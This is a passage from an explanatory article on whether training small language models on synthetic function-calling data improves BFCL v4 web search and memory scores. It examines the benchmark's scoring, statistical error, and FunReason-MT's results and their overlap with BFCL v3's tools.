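# Does training language models on function calling improve web search, memory and other agent tasks?

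## Function calling, agent tests and how transfer is measured

Function calling is how a language model operates other software. The model writes a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments, ordinary code runs the function, and the result goes back to the model as text. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) treat "function calling" and "tool use" as the same ability and consider it essential to agents, which are systems where a model acts over many steps. Developers often train small models for function calling on synthetic examples written by other models. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report that this training also raises scores on web search and memory tasks that were not in the training data. Whether those gains show that an ability has transferred depends on what the training teaches, what the tests require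 and how researchers measure the difference.

A record in a public dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, shows the whole exchange in miniature. The user asks for the current weather in New York City. Alongside the request the model receives a description of one available function, `web_search`, which takes a single argument, a text string named `query`. The model then outputs:

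`{"name": "web_search", "arguments": {"query": "current weather in New York City"}}`

The software returns a result, and the model replies to the user. In this record, the result is a placeholder that repeats the query, and the model's reply repeats the placeholder, so the reply contains no weather information. A model that imitates the record can still learn when to make a call, which function to name and where to put the argument, but not how to judge sources or search again after a poor result. Claims of transfer are hard to interpret in large part because a model can learn to make calls correctly without learning the skills the task requires.

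### Agents and two ways to train them

An agent repeats this exchange in a loop. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a common scheme called ReAct, in which the model writes some reasoning and an action at each step, reads what the environment returns, and chooses the next action given the whole history. The environment is the software on which the agent acts, such as a simulated shop, a file system or a search engine. The loop ends when the agent completes the task or reaches a limit on turns. The full record, called a trajectory, contains the instruction followed by each action in order, paired with the observation that came back. At the end, the environment gives the trajectory a reward between 0 and 1. Many environments give only 1 for success or 0 for failure.

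Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate finished trajectories by making the text the agent wrote in them more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, the environment rewards some of them, and training makes the actions in the rewarded attempts more probable.

The usual RL method for language-model agents is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each task the model makes a group of attempts, often eight. GRPO then scores every attempt against the rest of its group. In the form that Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, give, the score of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

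$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every action in an attempt receives that attempt's score, including poor steps in an attempt that succeeded by luck. Two other terms in the objective limit how far one update can move the model and how far the model can drift from a reference copy.

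If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This kind of RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Liu and colleagues had this problem with SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed near zero even after extensive RL, so they had to begin with SFT on expert demonstrations. SFT can introduce a behaviour that the model never produces unaided, but it also ties the model more closely to the examples.

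### Single-turn and multi-turn calls in BFCL v3

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a public benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, and papers on small tool-using models commonly report results on it. According to PyPI's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* page, where the Berkeley team distributes the test software, version 1 introduced single calls, version 2 added functions from companies and open-source contributors, version 3 added multi-turn tasks, and version 4 added web search, memory and format sensitivity.

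In a single-turn item, the model receives one request and a list of functions and must produce the right output in a single response. Some items offer one function, some offer several to choose from, and some require more than one call in the same response. BFCL labels the items prepared by its own experts "non-live" and those contributed by users "live". The subsets listed on the *BFCL-v4* page of the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, add up to 1,150 non-live and 1,351 live items.

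Patil and colleagues mark single-turn calls by checking the structure of each call, without running the function. Their checker parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, a breakdown of code into its parts, and compares the function name, parameter names and value types with a reference. This takes little enough work to cover thousands of functions, but a model can interpret the request correctly and still score zero if its call has the wrong structure.

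BFCL includes 1,124 items in which no listed function fits the request, so the right output is no call. One asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5, but the only function listed computes body mass index from weight and height. A model might wrongly call this function because it has a `height` parameter. BFCL classes these items as hallucination tests, and they guard against training that simply makes a model call functions more often.

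Multi-turn items run over several user messages, and the calls act on simulated software that keeps its state from one message to the next. A copy of BFCL v3 on Hugging Face contains an item with a file system and a small mathematics library. The model is expected to make a directory (`mkdir`), find a file (`find`), move it (`mv`), search for text (`grep`), count (`wc`) and compute a standard deviation (`standard_deviation`). According to EvalScope, the checker examines the state of the system at the end of each user turn. A model that makes the directory but doesn't move the file has therefore made an error, even if it later computes the standard deviation correctly.

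The multi-turn test has four parts of 200 tasks each. The base part supplies everything the model needs. The missing-function part withholds a function, and the model must recognise that it cannot yet do what the user wants. In the missing-parameter part, the user leaves out a necessary detail, and the model should ask for it rather than invent a value. The long-context part surrounds the task with far more text. The extra text evidently comes from the tools rather than the user, because the user prompts in the base and long-context parts have almost the same average length (808.43 and 808.41 characters) and the same minimum and maximum lengths.

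Multi-turn tasks are much harder than single calls. *FunReason-MT Technical Report* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) lists Claude Sonnet 4, a strong model of mid-2025, at 84.7% on single-turn items and 54.8% on multi-turn ones. A small model can score near the maximum on single-turn items and near the minimum on multi-turn ones, so training has much more room to raise its multi-turn score.

### Web search and memory in BFCL v4

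Version 4, from July 2025, adds 100 web search questions. Each one chains together several facts, typically two to four, with each answer supplying the subject of the next step. For example, one question asks how many games were won in 2024 by the NFL team from the birthplace of that year's Super Bowl halftime performer. The model has to find that the performer was Usher, that he was born in Dallas, that the Dallas team is the Cowboys, and that the Cowboys won seven games. The dataset accepts "7" or "seven".

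The score depends on the final answer. A model that picks the wrong year's performer in the first step will probably fail, even if it searches well after that. A model that remembers Usher's birthplace from its original training can skip a step. The score therefore reflects both search skill and stored knowledge, and training on function calls can add little of that knowledge.

The test runs every question in two settings. In the base setting, each search hit comes with a snippet, a short extract of the page. In the no-snippet setting, the model must open a page to read any of it, which takes more steps and brings in much more text. *AgenticQwen* (2026), a paper on small models for industrial tool use, attributes its 8-billion-parameter model's remaining deficit on web search mainly to context length, since the model can hold only 40,000 tokens (word fragments) and long pages exceed that.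 Such a limit will lower the score however well the model has learned to call functions.

Searches go to the live web through a paid service, SerpAPI. EvalScope warns that the results may all be zero if the account doesn't have enough credit, and the Berkeley software counts skipped categories as zero in its summary scores. A very low web search score is therefore worth checking before concluding that the model searches poorly. Because the search is live, the evidence for an answer can also change after the question's author recorded the answer.

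The memory test has 155 questions. The model first reads earlier conversations and decides what to save in a store. It then answers questions using the store instead of the conversation history. In an invented example, a user mentions that a delivery should go to a sister's flat in Leeds, and much later asks where the parcel is going. The model can answer only if it saved the address, kept it when space ran short, and can find it again.

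The instructions in *PORA* (2026), a paper on how much reasoning effort agents should spend, describe a core memory with seven slots and an archive with fifty. Core entries must stay under 300 characters, and archive notes are capped at 2,000. The model can add, replace, remove, search and retrieve entries. When the archive is full, the model has to merge older notes before it can save a new one, and the instructions explain how to do this step by step. Such detailed instructions are a reason for caution when comparing memory scores between papers, because another team may leave the model to discover the limits itself.

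Three kinds of store give the test its three settings:

- The key-value store files each entry under a name that the model chooses.
- The vector store retrieves entries by similarity of meaning, which a separate small model computes.
- The recursive summary is one running text that the model keeps rewriting.

With the summary, the model does not have to name entries or search for them later. With the vector store, it has to search for entries but not name them. The key-value store requires both, and a poorly chosen name in the first stage can lead to a wrong answer in the second. An average over the three can therefore hide a gain on one and a loss on another.

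Each test almost certainly uses the same questions in all its settings. In EvalScope's prompt statistics, the three memory settings have the same average length (646.46 characters), minimum and maximum, and the two web search settings also match each other on all three measures. The memory test produces 465 marks from 155 questions, and the web search test produces 200 marks from 100. Because a question that is hard in one setting is likely to be hard in another, these totals overstate how much independent evidence there is for estimating error.

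### The overall score

BFCL v4 combines its parts with fixed weights:

$$\text{Overall} = 0.4\,\text{Agentic} + 0.3\,\text{Multi-turn} + 0.1\,\text{Live} + 0.1\,\text{Non-live} + 0.1\,\text{Hallucination}$$

The agentic score is the unweighted mean of the web search and memory averages, each of which makes up a fifth of the overall score. Version 4 also added format sensitivity, which does not count toward the overall score.

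| Part | Marks | What earns a mark | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live single-turn | 1,150 | Call matches the reference structure | 10% |
| Live single-turn | 1,351 | Call matches the reference structure | 10% |
| Hallucination | 1,124 | Model makes no call | 10% |
| Multi-turn | 800 (200 tasks × 4 parts) | Correct system state after each turn | 30% |
| Web search | 200 (100 questions × 2 settings) | Final answer is on the accepted list | 20% |
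| Memory | 465 (155 questions × 3 stores) | Correct final answer | 20% |

A trial run of Qwen-Plus in EvalScope's documentation, with ten questions per part, illustrates the calculation. The model scored 70% and 40% in the two web search settings, averaging 55%, and 10%, 10% and 30% on the three memory stores, averaging 16.7%. The agentic score is the mean of those two averages, 35.8%. The model also scored 37.5% on multi-turn tasks, 85% on each of the two single-turn parts and 95% on hallucination, which brings its overall score to 52.1%.

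The weights give each item in the smallest tests the most influence. One web search item moves the overall score by 0.1 points, about thirteen times as much as an average live single-turn item, so a few lucky or unlucky searches can outweigh dozens of ordinary function calls.

*AgenticQwen* reports that Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a large open-weight model from 2025, scores 46.5% on web search (57.0% with snippets and 36.0% without) and 25.6% on memory. Its memory score varies widely by method, from 14.2% with the key-value store and 15.5% with the vector store to 47.1% with the recursive summary. Its agentic score is 36. The best models of 2026 do considerably better overall. LLM Reference's *BFCL* page, which tracked 56 model variants in October 2026, lists total scores from 7.2 to 77.5, though it does not record who ran the top evaluation or with what software. A total of 77.5 requires an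 agentic score of at least 44 even with full marks on everything else, and about 74 if the other parts average 80.

Results labelled "BFCL v4" may not include web search and memory. *ToolLoop* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic training data, describes BFCL v4 as 2,501 test instances of simple, multiple and parallel calls, which is exactly the number of live and non-live single-turn items combined. A gain on these items may be real and useful, but it is evidence only about single-turn calls.

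### Held-in and held-out gain

Xi and colleagues measure transfer by subtraction. They train a model in one environment, test it in that environment and in several others, and compare each score with the score of the base model, the same model before the training. If $S$ is a score, the held-in gain is

$$G_{\text{in}} = S_{\text{trained}}(\text{training environment}) - S_{\text{base}}(\text{training environment})$$

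and the held-out gain $G_{\text{out}}$ is the average of the same difference over environments absent from the training. Dividing one by the other gives the held-out share, $G_{\text{out}} / G_{\text{in}}$, which expresses how much of the improvement travelled.

In one run, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, by RL on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 87.86, a held-in gain of 72.56 points. Its average gain over four held-out environments was 6.29 points, or 8.7% of the held-in gain.

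The share is convenient for comparing very different experiments, but it can mislead without the two gains beside it. Xi and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on SearchQA, a question-answering environment with a search engine, and separately on TextCraft, a crafting game. The SearchQA run gained 14.93 points held-in and 5.91 held-out, a share of 40%. The TextCraft run gained 47.25 and 6.65, a share of 14%. TextCraft's held-out gain was slightly larger, but its share was much lower because its held-in gain was so large. The share is meaningless when the held-in gain is close to zero.

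Papers on function calling rarely fit this scheme neatly, because their training data are synthetic dialogues that may not belong to any single test environment. A rough equivalent is to compare the gain on web search or memory with the gain on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, which are much more like the training data.

### Base models, clean tests and repeated runs

A trained model's score alone cannot show transfer, because the base model may already have had the ability. A base score taken from another paper is not a reliable comparison either. Xu and colleagues measured a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 15.75% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. *PROOF-Gen* (2026), a paper on training small models on better-selected synthetic data, reports 23.6% for an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size on a 240-task version of the test. Compared directly, these scores would suggest a sizable training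 effect, but the gap of about eight points may come from a different selection of tasks, a different release of the model or different settings.

The comparison also has to include the scores that make up the average. In *PROOF-Gen*, the Qwen model's multi-turn score rose from 23.6% to 25.5% after training. Its score on the missing-function part rose from 11.7% to 31.7%, while its scores on the other three parts fell by between 1 and 7 points. The training seems to have taught the model to notice when it lacks a tool, which is useful but narrower than a general improvement at multi-turn work.

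A test can measure transfer only if nothing like it was in the training data. BFCL does little to ensure this, because it is public and has no official split between training and test items. AgentScope, an agent-software project, provides a script that splits the benchmark's questions into a training and a validation set. The Hugging Face copy of BFCL v3 stores each reference answer in a field for computing a reward, a layout suited to RL training. Both practices are acceptable if users report them, but they make it easier for test items to end up in someone's training set. Even without copied questions, a synthetic dataset may overlap with the test by using the same functions. *ToolLoop* addresses this by training a second version of its model on 10,000 examples that exclude functions overlapping with BFCL's. The two versions share a base model and settings, so the difference between them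 mainly reflects the overlap.

Repeated runs are necessary because results vary by chance. A model that samples its words at random can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, so Xi and colleagues average eight attempts at every task. The results of RL training also vary with the random seed and with when training stops, so Liu and colleagues repeat each experiment with three seeds and average the last four saved copies of the model.

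No amount of repetition removes the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. If a model answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of those one might have asked, the standard error of the score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The large Qwen model scored 57% on 100 web search questions with snippets, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.57 \times 0.43 / 100} = 0.0495$, or about 5 points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 47% to 67%. A score of 25% on the 155 memory questions has a standard error of 3.5 points.

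A gain is the difference between two scores, so it carries the error of both. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the gain would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With 100 questions, a rise from 20% to 25% would have a standard error of about 6 points, which is larger than the rise. Both models normally answer the same questions, so counting how many changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong gives a more sensitive test, but this requires results for each question, not just averages. The standard error formula is also only approximate when a model answers just three or four questions correctly, which is common for small models on web search.

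In *PROOF-Gen*, the base version of Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, scored exactly 12.5% in each of three runs. The spread between runs was zero, but the standard error for a score of 12.5% on 240 tasks is still 2.1 points. By the same calculation, the Qwen model's overall rise of 1.9 points could easily be chance, and so could each of the three falls. The rise of 20 points on the missing-function part is much less likely to be chance, because it is about 2.7 standard errors even with only 60 tasks.

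### Near and far transfer

Researchers use "generalisation" for both small and large changes in task. Liu and colleagues separate in-domain generalisation (near transfer), where the new tasks resemble the old ones, from cross-domain generalisation (far transfer), where the tools, states or goals differ substantially. In their examples, moving from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay is near transfer, and moving from shopping to mathematical problems is far transfer. They interpret much of the published evidence that RL generalises as evidence of near transfer.

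*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, then tested it in ALFWorld settings not used in training and on WebShop, a shopping task. The model succeeded on 66.7% of tasks in the new ALFWorld settings and 5.7% on WebShop. Adding an exercise in predicting how the environment responds to an action raised these figures to 76.3% and 10.8%. The comparison leaves out the untrained base model, so the higher WebShop score could mean either that ALFWorld training improved shopping or that the added exercise only reduced the harm it did.

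Papers use the terms "out-of-distribution" (OOD) and "out-of-domain" for both near and far transfer. *T²PO* (2026), a paper on stabilising RL for agents, trains its search agents on two question-answering datasets, NQ and HotpotQA, and labels other datasets in the same search task out-of-domain. This is near transfer, because the questions change but the agent is still searching for answers. Xu and colleagues train a model on synthetic multi-turn function calls and label BFCL v4 "Held-out (OOD)". This transfer is far with respect to the model's goals, since it must now research a question or manage a store of notes.

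In another respect the transfer is near, because the web search and memory tests belong to the same benchmark as the multi-turn tasks and also require the model to choose a function from a list and write a valid call to it. A base model that often gets this wrong will fail many searches even if it is good at research. Training that corrects its calls can then raise the web search score without making the model better at research.

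## A 4-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic function calls: FunReason-MT

FunReason-MT is the name of both a method for generating multi-turn function-calling dialogues and a 4-billion-parameter model trained on them. Xu and colleagues at Ant Group and two universities published both in October 2025. Training raised the model's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 15.75% to 57.75%. It also raised the web search score from 5% to 16%, although the team considers its data unrelated to web search. The paper reports a separate score for each search setting and each memory store, so readers can see where the average gains came from.

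### How the method builds a dialogue

FunReason-MT creates training dialogues by running a sequence of tool calls first and then writing a request that the sequence would satisfy. Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid the weaknesses of two common methods. In one, a program calls tools at random in a simulated environment and rarely produces the long sequences that a complicated tool needs. In the other, language models play the user and the assistant, and their dialogues tend to be easy, with nothing going wrong.

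The method starts from a graph that records which tools depend on which others. For each round of the dialogue it picks a target tool and tries to reach it. A tool $T_i$ is legal, meaning that the method may call it, only when all its prerequisites are in the set of tools already called:

$$I(T_i, \mathcal{T}_{\text{called}}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{Prerequisite}(T_i) \subseteq \mathcal{T}_{\text{called}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

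The method calls the target tool if it is legal, and otherwise calls the legal tool closest to it in the graph. Once the target has run, the method chooses among the legal tools at random. Every call runs in the environment with sampled arguments, so its result changes the state and can make more tools legal.

In the paper's example, the target is a tool that buys air tickets but accepts only zip codes. The record of the calls, or trace, looks like this:

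- `get_zipcode(city="Rivermist")` returns 83214.
- `get_zipcode(city="Stonebrook")` returns 74532.
- `buy_tickets(zipcodeA="83214", zipcodeB="74532")` returns ticket 14589.

A language model then condenses the trace into one imaginary "advanced tool", in this case `buy_tickets_adv`, which takes two city names and returns a ticket. The tool is used only to shape the request. A second language model reads its description and writes something a user might ask for. The description mentions cities but not zip codes, so the request is just to buy air tickets between Rivermist and Stonebrook. Xu and colleagues call this the hard query. The easy query would have included the instruction to look up both zip codes before buying the tickets. A model given the hard query has to work out for itself that it needs the codes.

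A third language model then writes the reasoning that leads from the request to the calls. It uses the real tools and a hint that buying tickets by city name means looking up two zip codes and then buying. A program compares the resulting calls with the trace. If they differ, a fourth model compares the wrong calls with the right ones and describes the mistake, and the method adds this description to the prompt for the next attempt. This repeats until the calls match. If the attempts run out first, the method discards the sample. The finished sample keeps the reasoning but leaves out the hint, so a model trained to imitate it learns to work out the missing step from the request and the tool list alone.

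This filter is better at guaranteeing that the calls are correct than that the reasoning is sound. After several corrections, the hints have revealed much of the answer, and a capable model can write a plausible argument for almost any sequence of calls. The reasoning may still be useful to imitate, but a match between the calls and the trace doesn't show that it is.

Repeating the whole procedure produces a dialogue of several turns. In a second example, the user first asks for the current directory and a list of everything in it, then asks to see one file in the `data` folder and the last seven lines of another in `data/raw`. The tools for reading files work only in the current directory, so the model has to enter `data`, read the first file, enter `raw` and read the second, without being told to change directories. HardGen, another method for generating difficult tool-use data, uses a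 similar pipeline.

In the finished ticket sample, the model makes all three calls in a single response. It cannot know the right codes until the lookups return, so it gives the ticket tool invented ones, 12345 and 67890. A strict comparison with the trace would reject this answer, so either the example is a loose illustration or the check ignores arguments that depend on earlier results. If the check ignores them, some of the data trains the model to invent values that it should wait for. That would be a bad habit for web search, where each query depends on what the last one found.

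### Training and the multi-turn result

The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from 2025 that accepts up to 256,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues trained it on 17,000 of their multi-turn samples (their model card gives 16,000), mixed with data from APIGen, an older pipeline for generating function-calling examples. They split each trajectory at every assistant response, so a dialogue with four responses becomes four training examples. In each example, the model learns only from the reasoning and answer in the current response. They used SFT first, then RL. The paper does not describe the tasks or reward for RL, so the larger part of the web search gain is hard to explain.

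Training also changed how the model answers. The base model is a version of Qwen3 that replies without a separate block of reasoning, but every training sample contains one. Xu and colleagues' published test code opens such a block at the start of each response and allows up to 20,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. Some of the improvement could therefore come from reasoning before answering rather than from learning function calling. The paper doesn't include Qwen's reasoning version of the same 4-billion-parameter model, which would have been a useful second baseline.

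On BFCL's 800 multi-turn tasks, the model's score rose from 15.75% to 46.90% after SFT and to 57.75% after RL. Across the four categories of these tasks, the total gain ranged from 36 points when the user leaves out a parameter to 45 when a function is missing. Single-turn scores rose from 78.19% to 85.47%. SFT lowered the score on the non-live single-turn items by 3 points, but RL more than made up the loss.

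Noise can't plausibly explain a gain of 42 points. The four parts reuse the same underlying tasks, but even if they counted as only 200 independent tasks, the standard error of the gain would be about 4 points. Each part has 200 tasks, so any score from a single test run must be a multiple of 0.5%. The scores for the base model and the RL model all are, but the SFT scores include 53.2% and 47.1%. These are probably averages over several runs, although Xu and colleagues don't mention any repeats.

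The comparison with other models is harder to interpret. The trained model beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 3 points and GPT-5 by 29. GPT-5 scored only 28.5%, while GPT-4o, an older and generally weaker model, scored 42.5%. The test must therefore depend heavily on something other than general ability, and familiarity with its tools and conventions is a likely candidate.

### Web search and memory, setting by setting

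Xu and colleagues state that their data is unrelated to the web search and memory tasks in BFCL v4. Web search rose from 5% to 9% after SFT and 16% after RL. Memory fell from 12.69% to 10.97% after SFT, then rose to 14.19% after RL. Multiplying each percentage by the number of questions that EvalScope lists gives whole numbers of correct answers:

| Setting | Questions | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
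|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search with snippets | 100 | 4 (4%) | 12 (12%) | 20 (20%) |
| Web search without snippets | 100 | 6 (6%) | 6 (6%) | 12 (12%) |
| Memory, key-value store | 155 | 18 (11.61%) | 2 (1.29%) | 9 (5.81%) |
| Memory, vector store | 155 | 18 (11.61%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Memory, recursive summary | 155 | 23 (14.84%) | 49 (31.61%) | 57 (36.77%) |

The paper also reports an overall BFCL v4 score, which rose from 8.85 to 15.10. This score corresponds to the leaderboard's agentic score and is not comparable with the leaderboard's totals. Web search accounts for 5.5 points of the 6.25-point gain.

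The memory average rose from 59 to 66 correct answers out of 465, and web search rose from 10 to 32 out of 200. If the answers were independent of one another, the memory gain of 1.5 percentage points would have a standard error of 2.24 points, so a change this small would be common even if training had no effect on the average. Under the same assumption, the web search gain of 11 points is 3.6 times its standard error of 3.02 points.

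The marks are not independent, because the settings of each test almost certainly reuse the same questions. In the extreme case, a model would get the same mark on a question in every setting, leaving only 155 independent marks for memory and 100 for web search. The standard error of the gain would then rise by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$ to 3.9 points for memory, and by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ to 4.3 points for web search. The memory gain would be less than half its standard error, and the web search gain would be about 2.6 times its standard error.

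A more sensitive test is to count the questions the RL model gained and lost relative to the base model. Xu and colleagues do not publish results for each question, but the least favourable case can be worked out from the totals. With snippets, the base model answered 4 questions correctly and the RL model 20, so at worst the RL model lost all 4 and gained 20 others. If training had made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 650 tries. Without snippets, the least favourable case is 12 gained and 6 lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance almost a quarter of the time. The evidence for better web search is therefore strong when the search results come with snippets and weak when the model has to open pages to read anything.

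On the memory tests, the model gained 34 correct answers with the recursive summary, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries even in the least favourable case. With the vector store, it lost all 18 of its correct answers and gained none. With the key-value store, it had a net loss of 9, which could be due to chance. The memory average stayed almost level because the large gain on one store offset the losses on the other two. Xu and colleagues conclude that their data consistently improves the model's agentic abilities, but the model did worse than its base on two of the three memory stores after SFT, and was still worse on both after RL.

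All these calculations account only for the choice of questions. Scores can also vary considerably between test runs, even when the model nearly always chooses the most probable word. CloudSurf Software used such a setting to test *CloudSurf 4B FC*, another small function-calling model. It ran the whole of BFCL v4 three times on one saved copy of the model, and the model card lists overall scores of 56.81, 54.39 and 54.91, a range of 2.4 points.

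The search service can also affect the web search score. The card for *toolcall 2b*, a 2-billion-parameter model, shows web search falling from 9.5% to 4.5% after training, with a note that a search quota limited the result. The FunReason-MT paper gives no sign of a quota problem. However, the captions to its results give a "last updated" date of 26 August 2025, so Xu and colleagues may have taken some comparison scores from the public leaderboard. If the base model's scores came from there, the base and trained models searched the live web at different times and perhaps with different test code.

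### Why the vector store may have fallen to zero

With the vector store, the base model answered 18 of 155 questions correctly, and the trained model answered none correctly after either training stage. Xu and colleagues do not explain the drop, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

A software fault may explain the two scores of exactly zero. Every question would fail if the separate small model that compares meanings failed, or if its output did not reach the trained model in a usable form. The scores of the four other specialised models in the paper's comparison also fit this explanation well, since they all fall between 11% and 21% on the same store. The test code that Xu and colleagues published differs from an ordinary setup in several ways. It joins consecutive tool results into a single message, and it replaces any reply that lacks the marker for the end of the reasoning with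 a fixed error sentence, so a model that reasoned past the token limit would lose its whole answer. However, the code treats the vector store the same way as the other stores, and the recursive summary did well, so something specific to the vector store would have to trigger the fault.

The model may instead have stopped saving information. The memory test leaves it to decide what to save, whereas every call in both printed training dialogues serves an explicit user request. A model trained on thousands of such dialogues could learn to act only when asked, and would then have nothing saved when the questions came. This would explain why the key-value score fell to 2 out of 155 after SFT, but it is hard to reconcile with the large improvement on the recursive summary, which also requires the model to write things down.

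A failure to retrieve fits the pattern across the stores better, because only the key-value and vector stores require the model to fetch the right entry. Training may have improved the model's reasoning about text already in its context but made it worse at searching for other text. One possible cause is that the model, in the printed dialogues, often plans several calls at once before it sees any result, whereas searching a vector store usually means trying a phrase, reading the results and trying another. The model could also be applying habits learned from one set of tools to unfamiliar tools that work differently. Experiments with unfamiliar memory tools test this more directly.

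The test logs could help show which explanation is correct. An empty store after the first stage would mean that the model saved nothing. A full store with few searches would indicate a retrieval problem, and many errors would indicate a software fault. Running the base model with the trained model's test code would also help, since a fault in that code should affect both models.

Excluding the vector store, the memory score rises from 41 to 66 correct out of 310 (13% to 21%). If the zero is a software fault, training improved memory by considerably more than the published 1.5 points. If it is a real effect of the training, the model lost an ability it had before, which the average doesn't show.

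### Tools and place names shared with BFCL v3

Xu and colleagues call BFCL v4 held-out but don't say this about BFCL v3. Their two printed examples indicate how close the training data is to the BFCL v3 test.

Rivermist and Stonebrook both appear in BFCL v3's files. In one task, a user in Rivermist is planning a trip to Stonebrook and wants to know the distance. The reference answer looks up both zip codes and passes 83214 and 74532 to a distance tool. The FunReason-MT example uses the same codes for the same towns. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) independently confirms the code for Rivermist with a Qwen3-4B answer to a BFCL task, which the scorer marked correct. In another BFCL task, the user asks about flying from Rivermist to Stonebrook. The tool names differ, since BFCL looks up zip codes with `get_zipcode_based_on_city`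 and books flights with `book_flight`, but two arbitrary five-digit codes are unlikely to match by chance.

The file system example matches BFCL even more closely. BFCL v3 has tools named `find`, `cat`, `cd` and `tail`, and the FunReason-MT dialogue calls them with the same parameter names and gets results under the same labels, such as `matches` for `find` and `last_lines` for `tail`. The model's reasoning also quotes the description of `tail`, including the awkward phrase "you can only perform on file at local directory", which appears in BFCL's description of the same tool. The remaining command, `pwd`, is too common to be informative, but the others leave little doubt that this part of the training data uses BFCL's simulated file system or a copy of it.

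The examples do not show that Xu and colleagues copied test questions. The files in their dialogue have random names such as `unggv.json` and `dtpsp.json`, whereas BFCL's tasks use names such as `final_report.pdf` and `test_results.json`. The method seems to have filled the same simulator with new random contents and generated new requests. The team released its training data, so anyone could count how many functions and requests it shares with the test, but the paper does not include this count.

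A model can learn a great deal about the test by practicing on the same tools, even if no questions are copied. For example, when a user asks to start the engine of BFCL's simulated car, the reference answer first locks all four doors and presses the brake pedal. In the EngGPT2 comparison, Qwen3-4B apparently discovered this by trial and error. It tried to start the engine four times, and between attempts it locked the doors, pressed the brake halfway and then pressed it fully. A dependency graph like FunReason-MT's would contain this order of steps as prerequisites, and a model trained on traces from that graph would have learned it before the test. The printed examples do not include the car's controls, but BFCL's zip code lookup is in the same group of tools as those controls.

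The hard queries also closely match what BFCL tests. In the same comparison, Llama-3.2-3B passed the city names San Francisco and Rivermist straight to the distance tool, which accepts only zip codes. Gemma-3-4b-it listed the lookups but invented the codes in the same response. Its answer was wrong and had other errors too. The ticket example trains a model to avoid Llama's mistake, using the same kind of lookup and one of the same towns.

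This overlap makes the 42-point gain strictly a held-in result, because the model was tested partly or largely on tools it had trained with. The improvement is still real, and the method could help anyone who needs a small model to operate a known set of tools. But the gain is weak evidence that the model handles new tools better. The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 shows only that a small model trained on a test's tools can outscore large models that may not have been. Training a second version without the shared functions, the control used in *ToolLoop*, would show how much of the gain depends on them.

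The overlap is less damaging for version 4. None of the matching tools searches the web or manages stored notes, so the printed examples don't contradict the claim that the data is unrelated to those tasks. It is unclear whether the claim also holds for the APIGen data, because the paper doesn't report whether any of APIGen's functions involve search or storage. The training data and BFCL v4 do share a format. FunReason-MT's samples write calls as a bracketed list, such as `[pwd(), find(path=".")]`, and Llama-3.2-3B used the same format when it answered the BFCL task. Learning this format could account for some of the web search gain.

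The web search gain of 11 points is 26% of the 42-point multi-turn gain, and the memory gain is about 4% of it. These held-out shares are hard to interpret because the overlap probably inflates the multi-turn gain. If part of the 42 points comes from knowledge of BFCL's particular tools, which could not help with web search, then more than 26% of the more general skill carried over to web search.

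Practice on multi-turn calls does not seem to be enough to produce the web search gain. The 3-billion-parameter xLAM-2-3b-fc-r, which the paper includes for comparison, scored 57.12% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, almost the same as FunReason-MT, but only 1.5% on web search. This is weak evidence at best, because xLAM has a different base model and the paper gives no score for it before training. Still, it makes it less likely that the gain comes only from making correct function calls, since xLAM evidently makes them on the multi-turn tasks.

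The hidden steps in the hard queries could account for the difference. To buy a ticket between two cities, the model has to identify the missing zip code and look it up, just as it has to find a performer's birthplace before it can answer a question about their home team. This would be genuine transfer of a habit of working out what information is missing. The long reasoning block could also account for the difference, in which case almost any training that taught the model to reason at length before each call might have worked as well. Training the same base model on the easy queries, with reasoning of similar length, would distinguish the two explanations.

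## One Llama model after several kinds of tool training

FunReason-MT and xLAM-2-3b-fc-r have different base models, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, allows a closer comparison because several teams have trained it to call functions, and the resulting models have scores on BFCL v4's web search and memory tests.

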